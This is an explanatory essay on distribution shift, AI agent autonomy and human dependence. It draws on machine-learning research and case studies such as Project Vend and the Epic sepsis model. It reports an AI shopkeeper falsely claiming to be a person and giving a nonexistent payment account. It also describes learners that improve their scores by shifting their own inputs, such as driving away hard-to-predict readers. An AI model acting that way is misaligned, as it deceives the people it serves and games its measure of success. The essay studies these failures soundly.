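# Distribution shift and human dependence as AI systems become more autonomous and innovative

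## The question and the argument in outline

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an AI system was trained on and those it is used in. Engineers have faced it for as long as they have built systems that learn from examples. A speech recogniser trained on recordings from quiet offices does worse in a busy kitchen, so its makers collect kitchen recordings and retrain it. The problem becomes more serious as AI systems act for longer without supervision and begin to produce new ideas and methods, and as the people, firms and public bodies that use them lose the staff or skill to do without them. One early treatment is Leon_Lang's *Distribution Shifts and The Importance of AI Safety* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

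### Training, testing and deployment

Suppose a furniture maker wants software to do its buying. The company has records of 40,000 past orders, showing what the workshop needed, which suppliers quoted, which one the buyers chose, and whether the goods arrived on time and in good order. Training adjusts the software's internal numbers, over many passes through the records, until its choices match the ones that turned out well. The training distribution is the range of situations in the records and how often each occurs. Here it consists mostly of orders for timber, screws and varnish from a couple of hundred wholesalers, who hold stock and invoice after delivery.

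The company next tests the software on 4,000 of the orders that it kept back and the software has never processed. The software picks a sound supplier for 98% of them. The company then deploys the purchasing agent, or puts it to use on real work, by connecting it to the company's email and accounts, and the agent starts placing orders.

In the second month, a new kind of supplier appears, a broker that holds no stock and buys from whichever factory has a surplus that week. It quotes low prices within seconds and requires payment in advance. In the old records, fast quotes and low prices came from large, dependable wholesalers, so the agent ranks the broker first. That ranking may be right, but the 98 per cent result is not evidence for it, because the test orders came from the same records as the training orders and included no brokers.

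Let *p* be the share of orders that involve an unfamiliar kind of supplier, *f* the error rate on familiar orders and *u* the error rate on unfamiliar ones. The overall error rate is (1 − *p*)*f* + *pu*. In the test *p* was zero, so the test measured *f*, at 2 per cent, but gave no information about *u*. If brokers come to account for a tenth of orders and the agent gets 30 per cent of those wrong, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 per cent. If it gets only 2 per cent of them wrong, the overall rate stays at 2 per cent.

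Statisticians state the condition as an assumption that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The LessWrong forum discussion *distributional shifts* points out that this assumption sometimes makes it possible to prove that a method will generalise. It adds that people who praise a model for generalising usually mean that it also works on data with a somewhat different distribution, which the proof does not cover.

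Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested a real system similar to the hypothetical purchasing agent. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of Claude, the company's language model, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two sellers of Dutch specialities when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk. But it also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and for a day or so claimed to be a person who would make deliveries.

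Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes an improved version of the company's AI-run shop, with newer models, better tools and sensible prices. The shopkeeping agent still had no means of paying, so a human checked each purchase. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The agent and a second agent acting as its manager were both ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that an American law of 1958 bans onion futures. This may be an example of distribution shift, but it is not a clear case, because Anthropic had not trained the model specifically as a shopkeeper, the staff were often trying to trip it up, and Anthropic suspected that many of the failures came from training the model to be helpful.

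### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy here means how long and how widely a system acts without a person choosing or approving its steps. Researchers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents (AI systems that can act through software tools) and names each after the role left to the user. The table applies these levels to the furniture maker.

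| Level and user's role | What the purchasing agent does | What the buyer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Summarises quotes when the buyer asks | Directs all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a buying plan and handles some of the orders | Edits the plan and takes over any order |
| 3. Consultant | Runs the buying and asks about preferences | Comments and requests changes, perhaps with no direct way to take over |
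| 4. Approver | Orders alone, and stops for a missing password or a payment that needs a signature | Approves or refuses |
| 5. Observer | Buys, pays and works around obstacles | Reads the log and can switch everything off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define roughly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has little agency and a great deal of autonomy.

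Products on sale already span the scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 of them using public documents, without testing how they behaved. Chat assistants were rated at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 to 5. On business platforms, a customer sets up the agent by hand at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a change in a database.

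The five levels leave out duration, the other half of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures it for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median stretch of work between a human message and the agent's next stop was about 45 seconds and barely changed. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across several model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, along with better models.

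Innovation means producing ideas, methods or products that work and were not in the training data. Reliance means using an AI system's output or action without redoing the work oneself. Dependence is what a person or institution would lose if the AI went away now, given present skills, staff and alternatives. The furniture maker relies on its agent from the first day, but it hardly depends on the agent while three experienced buyers are still on staff.

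### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Greater autonomy and greater innovation each take an AI system further from its training conditions.
2. Further from those conditions, its behaviour is less reliable, either in skill or in the goals it pursues.
3. The same two qualities make the system more useful, so people and institutions come to depend on it.
4. Dependence makes failures harder to notice and costlier to undo.

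The conclusion is that the harm from distribution shift can grow even while the rate of error falls.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that each step in an argument of this kind needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the whole chain. They are concerned with far more extreme outcomes, but the same standard applies here.

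The mechanism behind Premise 1 is simple. A buyer who approves every step will turn away an odd supplier before the agent has to deal with it, but an agent working alone has no such filter. The agent's own orders also change what it meets next, because suppliers who learn that fast, cheap quotes win will send more of them. Measurements would support the premise if they showed that longer unsupervised runs, wider permissions or more original output go with situations that are rarer in the training data. The calculator agent counts against any sweeping version of the premise, since it can run alone for years and meet only sums. A developer's success in training agents on long unsupervised runs through many simulated markets would also count against a sweeping version, because such training widens the training distribution along with the use. Researchers testing the premise have to settle how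 far each situation is from the training data before they look at the failures, because treating every failure as proof that the situation was unfamiliar would make the premise true by definition.

Premise 2 is plausible because developers usually fix the faults they see in training, so the remaining faults will tend to appear in situations that training did not cover. There is also some direct evidence. The *generalization and caution agenda*, a research programme on how AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations, cites work by Zhang and colleagues for the claim that language models of all sizes do worse under distribution shift in a wide range of settings. The premise covers failures of both skill and goal. The purchasing agent might misread the broker's contract, which is a failure of skill. It might instead read the contract perfectly and still choose the low quote, because low quotes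 and good buying had always gone together in training, and greater skill could make this failure of goal worse.

An agent that stayed accurate on unfamiliar cases, or that stopped and asked when it reached them, would count against premise 2. There are hints that agents may do the second. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But complex tasks are not necessarily unfamiliar, and Anthropic adds that the model may not be stopping at the right moments.

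Premise 3 concerns human dependence. In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. This is good evidence that programmers who use this one product increasingly rely on it. It is much weaker evidence of dependence, because it doesn't show what they could still do without the product. To establish dependence, one would have to look at how much work stopped during withdrawals and outages, for how long, and who was able to take it over. If users could easily switch to alternatives, that would count against the premise. Nine of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined let the customer choose among models from different providers. However, nearly all 30 run on three families of model, so a customer who changes products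 may still be using the same underlying model.

Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension. If an agent fails often and visibly, people stop using it and don't come to depend on it. The argument therefore applies only when failures are rare enough, or hidden enough, that users think the agent's usefulness on ordinary work outweighs them. The broker case meets this condition, because the agent still handles timber and varnish very well.

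The evidence now available on premise 4 is mixed. Feng and colleagues worry that users who have become approvers will drift into rubber-stamping, and that with no user involved at all, small errors will compound over many steps. But Anthropic's more experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had stopped checking each action beforehand and instead stepped in when something went wrong, which looks like another kind of active supervision. Across the wider traffic from Anthropic's business customers, 73 per cent of agents' actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring, but they come from a single provider in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude itself did the classifying, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes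 are often easy to undo.

Dependence on AI can make an action harder to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever approves it, so a payment to a broker who has vanished is lost even if a human signed for it. But the paper also counts the practical difficulty of reversal as part of reversibility, and this can depend on whether a company still has staff who can step in. If a timber order is cancelled, a company with buyers can quickly find another supplier, but one that no longer employs any may have to stop its workshop.

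### Shift without dependence, and dependence without shift

Premises 1 and 3 can each hold without the other. Anthropic's shopkeeper repeatedly ran into odd situations, but nobody depended on it, since the staff would have bought their drinks elsewhere if it had closed. People can also come to depend on a system with very little autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, lists over-reliance as a risk for people who use agents at level 1 of an autonomy scale. A furniture maker could use an agent for ten years to buy the same screws from the same wholesalers, let its last human buyer retire, and then depend wholly on a system that had never faced conditions unlike those it was trained on.

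### How harm can grow while errors fall

The loss from failures in a year is the number of decisions, times the share that go wrong, times the average cost of a failure. In an invented example, the purchasing agent places 1,000 orders in its first year and gets 5 per cent wrong, mostly with brokers. A buyer catches each mistake within days, at a cost of $400, so the 50 mistakes cost the company $20,000, or $20 an order.

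By the third year the company has retrained the agent on brokers, and the error rate is down to 1 per cent. The agent now places 10,000 orders. The mistakes it still makes involve kinds of supplier that are new to both the agent and the remaining staff, so they take months to discover and cost $5,000 each. The 100 errors cost $500,000, or $50 an order, so the loss is 25 times what it was even though the error rate has fallen to a fifth.

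Most of that increase comes from two assumptions, higher volume and a higher cost per failure, and only the second concerns dependence. Tenfold volume would raise the total loss under any technology, and the company gets ten times as many orders placed in return. The cost per failure determines whether the loss per order rises. If each failure in the third year cost $1,000 instead of $5,000, the total loss would be $100,000, still five times the first year's, but the loss per order would be only $10, half the first year's. The company could reasonably be content with that, particularly if its human buyers used to make mistakes too.

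## What distribution shift is and how distance from training is measured

A new kind of supplier, like the broker in the furniture maker's inbox, is only one way conditions can change. Statisticians describe such changes using *x* for the input a system receives and *y* for the right answer. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer given the input. Their product is the joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x), which also equals P(y)P(x|y). The definitions below apply whatever causes the change, whether it is a new scanner, a virus or the system's own actions.

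### Covariate, label and concept shift

For example, a developer might train software on the records of one city hospital to examine chest X-rays for bacterial pneumonia. Here *x* is the X-ray and *y* is the diagnosis.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. If the software moves to a hospital with much older patients, more of the X-rays will show scarred lungs and old fractures, but any particular X-ray still means what it meant before. The software may still do badly if it was trained on few X-rays like these.

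Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a certain patch appears on the X-rays of 60 per cent of patients with bacterial pneumonia and 10 per cent of patients without it. If 10 per cent of patients have the disease, the patch implies a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40 per cent. Then an outbreak raises the share of patients with the disease to 40 per cent. The patch is as common as before in each group, but it now implies a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06), or 80 per cent. In this example, the hospital only has to update one number, the share of patients with the disease. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends assuming label shift where *y* causes *x*, as diseases cause symptoms.

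Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). In the simplest case, P(x) stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy haze on X-rays that doctors might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and after 2020 might label COVID-19 pneumonia. This change can't be detected from the X-rays alone, because the distribution of images hasn't changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

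Real changes do not always fit these categories. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a disease that moves between age groups while its overall frequency stays constant, so P(y) stays the same but P(y|age) changes. The terminology also varies between papers. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for any change in P(y|x), which most of the other works would call concept shift.

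### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a ceiling on the error that a classifier can make after a move. For a rule *h* that sorts cases into two classes,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

where S is the source domain (the old hospital), T is the target domain (the new one), and ε is the error rate in each. Their full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating *d* from a limited sample.

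The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the ordinary test error. The second depends on H, the set of rules the model could have ended up with after training. Any two rules in H can be compared by how often they disagree about X-rays from the old hospital and how often they disagree about X-rays from the new one. Half of *d* is the largest difference between those two frequencies for any pair of rules. Calculating it doesn't require the correct diagnoses, since it compares the rules only with each other.

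The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates at the two hospitals that any single rule in H can achieve. A large λ means that no rule in H works well at both. If the doctors at the two hospitals use "pneumonia" for different conditions, λ is large, and more training on the old hospital's records won't help.

Suppose the test error at the old hospital is 5 per cent. The two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between the hospitals disagree about 4 per cent of the old X-rays and 14 per cent of the new ones, so half of *d* is 10 points. The best common rule gets 2 per cent wrong at the old hospital and 3 per cent wrong at the new one, so λ is 5 points. The error at the new hospital is then at most 5 + 10 + 5, or 20 per cent. This is only an upper limit, and the actual error could be 5 per cent or 1 per cent, so a large divergence does not mean that the error will be large.

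Because *d* depends on H, distance from training depends partly on the model. Suppose the new hospital's scanner makes every picture brighter than any picture at the old one. If the rules in H can use brightness, H may include one rule that labels only bright pictures as pneumonia and another that labels nothing as pneumonia. These two rules give the same label to every picture at the old hospital and different labels to every picture at the new one. Half of *d* is then 1, its maximum, and the bound places no limit on the error. If the software instead first adjusts all pictures to the same brightness, and the two hospitals' pictures differ in no other way, no rule can distinguish the hospitals and *d* is zero. The patients and scanners are the same in both cases, so "further from training" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the model. However, if brightness carried information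 about the disease, removing it would raise the other two terms of the bound.

Researchers can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to guess which domain a case came from. If it misclassifies a fraction *e* of an even mixture, half the estimated divergence is 1 − 2*e*, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This gives a lower bound on the *d* in the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews. They trained simple classifiers to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews of products such as books and kitchenware, then tested them on reviews of clothing. The more distant the source of the training reviews, the higher the error on clothing, so the distances were useful for ranking the sources. But for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above ½, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than random guessing.

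Researchers can compute this distance before they look at failures, as Premise 1 of the argument requires. They need samples of both the training data and the new situations, which outsiders often lack for commercial models. The measure also leaves out λ, which nobody can estimate without correct answers from the new domain.

### Hard cases for the idea of distance

Another approach measures distance geometrically. If each patient in the training data is plotted as a point, with age on one axis and temperature on the other, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. Researchers usually assume that models fail when they extrapolate.

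Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 measurements per case, practically every new case falls outside the hull. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball of *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of measurements. When *d* is large, keeping new cases inside the hull takes about 2^(d/2)/d training cases, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. They also tested pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using the 512 internal features that a trained network computes for each one. The hull of the training pictures contained 90 per cent of the test pictures when they used 10 of the features, 26 per cent with 20, and 1 per cent with 30.

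*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that images only appear to have so many dimensions, because real ones lie on a much simpler surface within the space of all possible pictures. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In their simulations, interpolation fails even for data on a one-dimensional curve if the curve bends through enough dimensions. They seem right about the hull. But networks do well on those ImageNet test pictures, so being outside the hull cannot be what makes a model fail, as they also conclude. An ordinary X-ray from the old hospital is extrapolation in their sense but still comes from the training distribution, so their result is not evidence for premise 2.

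A language model trained on most public text poses the opposite problem, since hardly any topic is wholly new to it. How often a topic appeared in training still matters. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, describes a model that identifies land use from satellite photographs. Its training pictures included both the Americas and Africa, but it was 55.3 per cent accurate on the Americas and 32.8 per cent on Africa. A language model may similarly have been trained on a thousand accounts of routine contracts and only two of the kind it is now handling. Text about a situation also differs from the situation itself. For example, a model could have been trained on every published article about brokers without ever having had to pay one.

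A third difficulty is that the stakes can rise without any distribution shift. Suppose a hospital first uses the X-ray software to give doctors a second opinion, and later lets it decide alone who goes home. If the patients are the same, then P(x), P(y|x), *d*, λ and the expected error rate do not change, but each error does more harm. That danger falls under premise 4. Higher stakes do count as distribution shift if they change the input, as when an agent that practised with pretend money receives a message that the money is real.

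### What happened to image classifiers

Distribution shift can occur even when researchers try carefully to avoid it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs by following the original method, with the same photo website, pictures from a similar period and the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a broad range of models. The best model dropped from 83 to 72 per cent, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress. Sampling error could account for only about one point. The ranking of the models barely changed, which suggests that they had not adapted too closely to the old test. Accuracy almost returned to its old level when the researchers kept only the easiest new pictures, so they attribute the drop to slightly harder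 photographs.

WILDS covers larger changes, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and later years. On all ten of its datasets, models trained in the standard way were substantially less accurate after the shift. This is weaker support for premise 2 than it seems, since Koh and colleagues chose the datasets partly because the shift lowered performance. They left out others, including some on driving scenes and restaurant reviews, where the shift made no appreciable difference. WILDS can therefore show how large a drop in accuracy may be, but not how often drops occur.

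According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of 86 radiology algorithms found that 81 per cent did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the algorithms therefore did worse, but by less than 0.1.

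Developers can often use a model's accuracy on familiar data to predict its accuracy on shifted data. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted these two accuracies against each other. After a standard rescaling of the axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. For satellite photographs, the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between models. In those cases, models that scored better on the ordinary test reliably scored better after the shift, although their scores could still drop sharply.

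The trend was weaker or absent for some artificial corruptions of pictures, such as added noise, for one version of a wildlife-photograph task, and for slides of breast tissue from a hospital not in the training data. Models that were all 95 per cent accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on slides from the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the trend. The models with the best ordinary scores then do worst after the shift, so a buyer choosing between two products by their test scores would choose the wrong one.

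### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all stays.

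Part of the fall in the Epic sepsis model's accuracy came from a different definition of the outcome, *y*, so this is a less clear case of distribution shift than people often suggest. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a clinician acted. His team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after treatment had begun. Singh says that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. New patients may also have contributed to the fall. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

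Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic had also changed the algorithm, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning. Even with the second version, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

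### Whether better models have narrowed the gap

For images, whether the gap has narrowed depends on how it is calculated. It has narrowed when measured in percentage points. In the ImageNet study, the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known early network, fell 12.5 points on the new pictures, from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, while the best model lost 10.7 points. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of pictures, the loss shrank from 12.5 points for the weakest listed method to 2.9 for the best.

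The gap between error rates on the original and new tests has widened when measured as a multiple of the original rate. On ImageNet, AlexNet's error rate rose from 43.5 to 56.0 per cent, a factor of 1.3, while the best model's rose from 17.1 to 27.8 per cent, a factor of 1.6. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent. Better models made fewer mistakes in every condition, but anyone who had planned around the published error rate would have underestimated errors by a larger factor with the best model than with the worst.

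When Miller and colleagues varied the size of CIFAR-10 models, the length of training or the amount of training data, the models moved up or down the same line. Training first on a larger and more varied dataset sometimes moved the models to a different line, as it did for wildlife photographs, but not always.

None of this evidence shows whether the gap is shrinking for large language models. Zhang and colleagues found that language models of all sizes do worse under shift, so size has not eliminated the gap, but it may have narrowed it. To find out, researchers would need to test models of several sizes, with known training text, on two sets of questions that are equally hard but not equally familiar. Rising scores on a difficult benchmark aren't enough, because a newer model may have trained on more material like the benchmark without getting any better at unfamiliar questions.

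### Why failures are silent, and how well detection works

A classifier's wrong answer to an unfamiliar case usually looks just like a right answer to a familiar one. The classifier divides its confidence among the labels it learned in training, and "unfamiliar" is seldom one of them. Its confidence can even grow as cases get further from the training data. Many classifiers compute a score *s* and turn it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), so a score of 2 becomes 88 per cent. If a brighter scanner doubles the score to 4, the probability becomes 98 per cent, though the brighter image contains no more evidence for the answer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns of systems that keep making confident errors because they do not detect that the context has changed. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 skin-lesion challenge in which the best algorithm's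 balanced accuracy (its average over the diagnoses) fell from 82.0 per cent on familiar data to 58.8 per cent on more varied data. Diagnoses missing from the training set were particularly difficult.

The correct answer may also become available late or not at all. When the sepsis model misses a patient, the hospital finds out only if a clinician diagnoses the sepsis, and clinicians sometimes miss it too.

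Detecting a change across a stream of inputs is easier than judging a single input, because small differences add up over many cases. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts in a set of 186,266 retinal photographs and concluded that effective tools exist for detecting clinically relevant shifts. It recommends testing next on shifts that a deployed product has encountered. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates how much accuracy is lost on new data without needing the right answers, using how often different models agree with one another on that data. This method relies on the straight-line trend, so it is least useful where models vary as widely as they did on the breast-tissue slides. A method that looks only at inputs will miss a pure concept shift, in which the inputs don't change.

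Detecting unfamiliar inputs has worked less well for systems that act. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024) tested it on game-playing agents that had learned the wrong goal. Sophisticated detectors did worse than a simple rule that had the agent ask for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it.

One warning sign in a language model is a low probability assigned to its own answer. A model's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, answers given 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, Plaut, Khanh and Trinh (2025) found that language models were well calibrated before the extra training that turns them into chat assistants. The extra training broke this calibration, but the probabilities still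 helped to predict which answers were correct, so a developer could use them to choose which answers a person should check. That is some help with multiple-choice questions, but an agent on a long task makes many choices in a row, and a bad early choice may look safe until much later.

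## Does acting with more autonomy take a system further from its training?

An agent's mistakes affect the situations it faces next. If the furniture maker's agent pays a deposit to the wrong broker, it then has to deal with a missing delivery, an argument about the deposit and a timber shortage. The company's old records may contain few examples of any of these. This is called self-generated shift, meaning distribution shift caused by a system's own actions or discoveries. A classifier that misreads an X-ray doesn't cause this kind of shift, because its next X-ray comes from the same queue of patients either way.

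### How errors compound

The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and *e* the imitator's error rate per step, measured in situations the expert reached. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that if the penalty for each step is at most 1, the imitator's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²*e*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that after one mistake the imitator may reach situations unlike any in the expert's recordings, where it has no examples to follow.

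The limit is the average number of mistakes per run multiplied by the most steps each mistake can spoil. The imitator makes an average of *Te* mistakes per run while it is still on the expert's path, and each can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most *T*. With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the imitator goes wrong in about one run in ten and can lose up to 100 steps each time, so the average loss is at most 10 steps per run. If a mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be 0.1 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps quadruples the limit, from 10 to 40, but only doubles the loss from isolated mistakes, from 0.1 to 0.2.

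A loss of 10 requires all the mistakes to fall on the first step. If they are spread evenly, each spoils about half a run, so the average loss is about 5. Ross and colleagues cite a case of this kind, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous output. By their formula, an error rate of 0.001 can produce about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200.

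Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The imitator first learns from recordings of the expert. It then performs the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the imitator reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, trains a new imitator on all of it, and repeats. In a driving game, the data soon include views from the edge of the track, where a good driver seldom goes, along with the steering that brings the car back. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

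With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about *uTe*, plus a constant, where *e* is the error rate in the situations the imitator reaches and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the same error rate and 100 steps, the *uTe* part is 0.1 if *u* is 1, and 0.5 if *u* is 5. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, *u* is 100 and that part is back to 10. For the purchasing agent, *u* is small when a buyer can cancel a wrong order the next morning, and large when the agent has paid a broker who has since vanished.

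Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that imitation without DAgger can also avoid quadratic growth. They train the imitator with a penalty that is larger when it gave the expert's action a lower probability. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the imitator's model can reproduce the expert exactly, and that it uses one set of parameters for all steps. Under these assumptions, the chance that a run ever leaves the expert's path depends on the number of demonstrations and not on the length of the task. If one run in 100 leaves the path, the average loss is at most 1 step in a task of 100 steps and 2 steps in a task of 200, which is linear growth.

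This is compatible with the 2010 result because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more information, so the error rate per step can fall. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss relative to task length did not grow, which is consistent with the theory. Results for generating text were similar but less clear.

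Quadratic growth can return if the imitator learns a separate rule for every step, or if the expert's choices vary and mistakes are hard to recover from. Foster and colleagues also think plain imitation is probably unstable in some practical settings, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why. Their guarantee holds only when the imitator works in the same environment as the expert, so it would not apply to the purchasing agent when brokers enter the market.

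### When the world responds

An agent can also shift its own inputs without making any mistake, because people respond to what it does. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their example, a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to such a shift is to retrain the model on newer data, but the new model changes the data again, and this cycle may never stabilize.

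Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles under certain conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the central condition as ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two quantities describe the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. The loss can be pictured as a bowl with the best model at the bottom. The bowl's curvature is at least γ, so a large γ gives a clear lowest point, while β limits how abruptly the slope changes when the data or parameters change. Retraining therefore settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss has a clear enough lowest point.

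The condition is easier to apply as a ratio, ρ = εβ/γ. Suppose one round of retraining moves the parameters by 8 units. If ρ is 0.5, the next three moves are at most 4, 2 and 1 units. If ρ is 1.5, there is no such guarantee, and the moves could grow to 12, 18 and 27. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) refers to examples in which retraining diverges when ρ is above 1. A neural network's loss rarely forms a single bowl, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes that requirement but makes a different assumption about how the data respond. The original theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which would not hold if suppliers kept learning how the purchasing agent chooses.

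Even when retraining settles on a model, that model may not have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the forecast itself. If each effect has a strength of 0.2, successive rounds of retraining produce forecasts 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 away from one half, approaching 0.25. A forecast 0.33 away from one half would have a lower average error because it would make the coin more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't find that forecast because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how the new forecast will change the coin.

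Some other training methods can find such forecasts. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The researchers built a small test in which predicting one number badly makes another number easier to predict later. Learners with ordinary training did not sacrifice the first prediction to improve the second. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This often produced learners that did make the bad prediction, although the measure of success had not changed.

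In a simulated news service, the outer loop also made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier changes. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation. Both settings were artificial, and the researchers had built the possibility of shift into them, so the experiments show only that changing the training method can make a system exploit that possibility.

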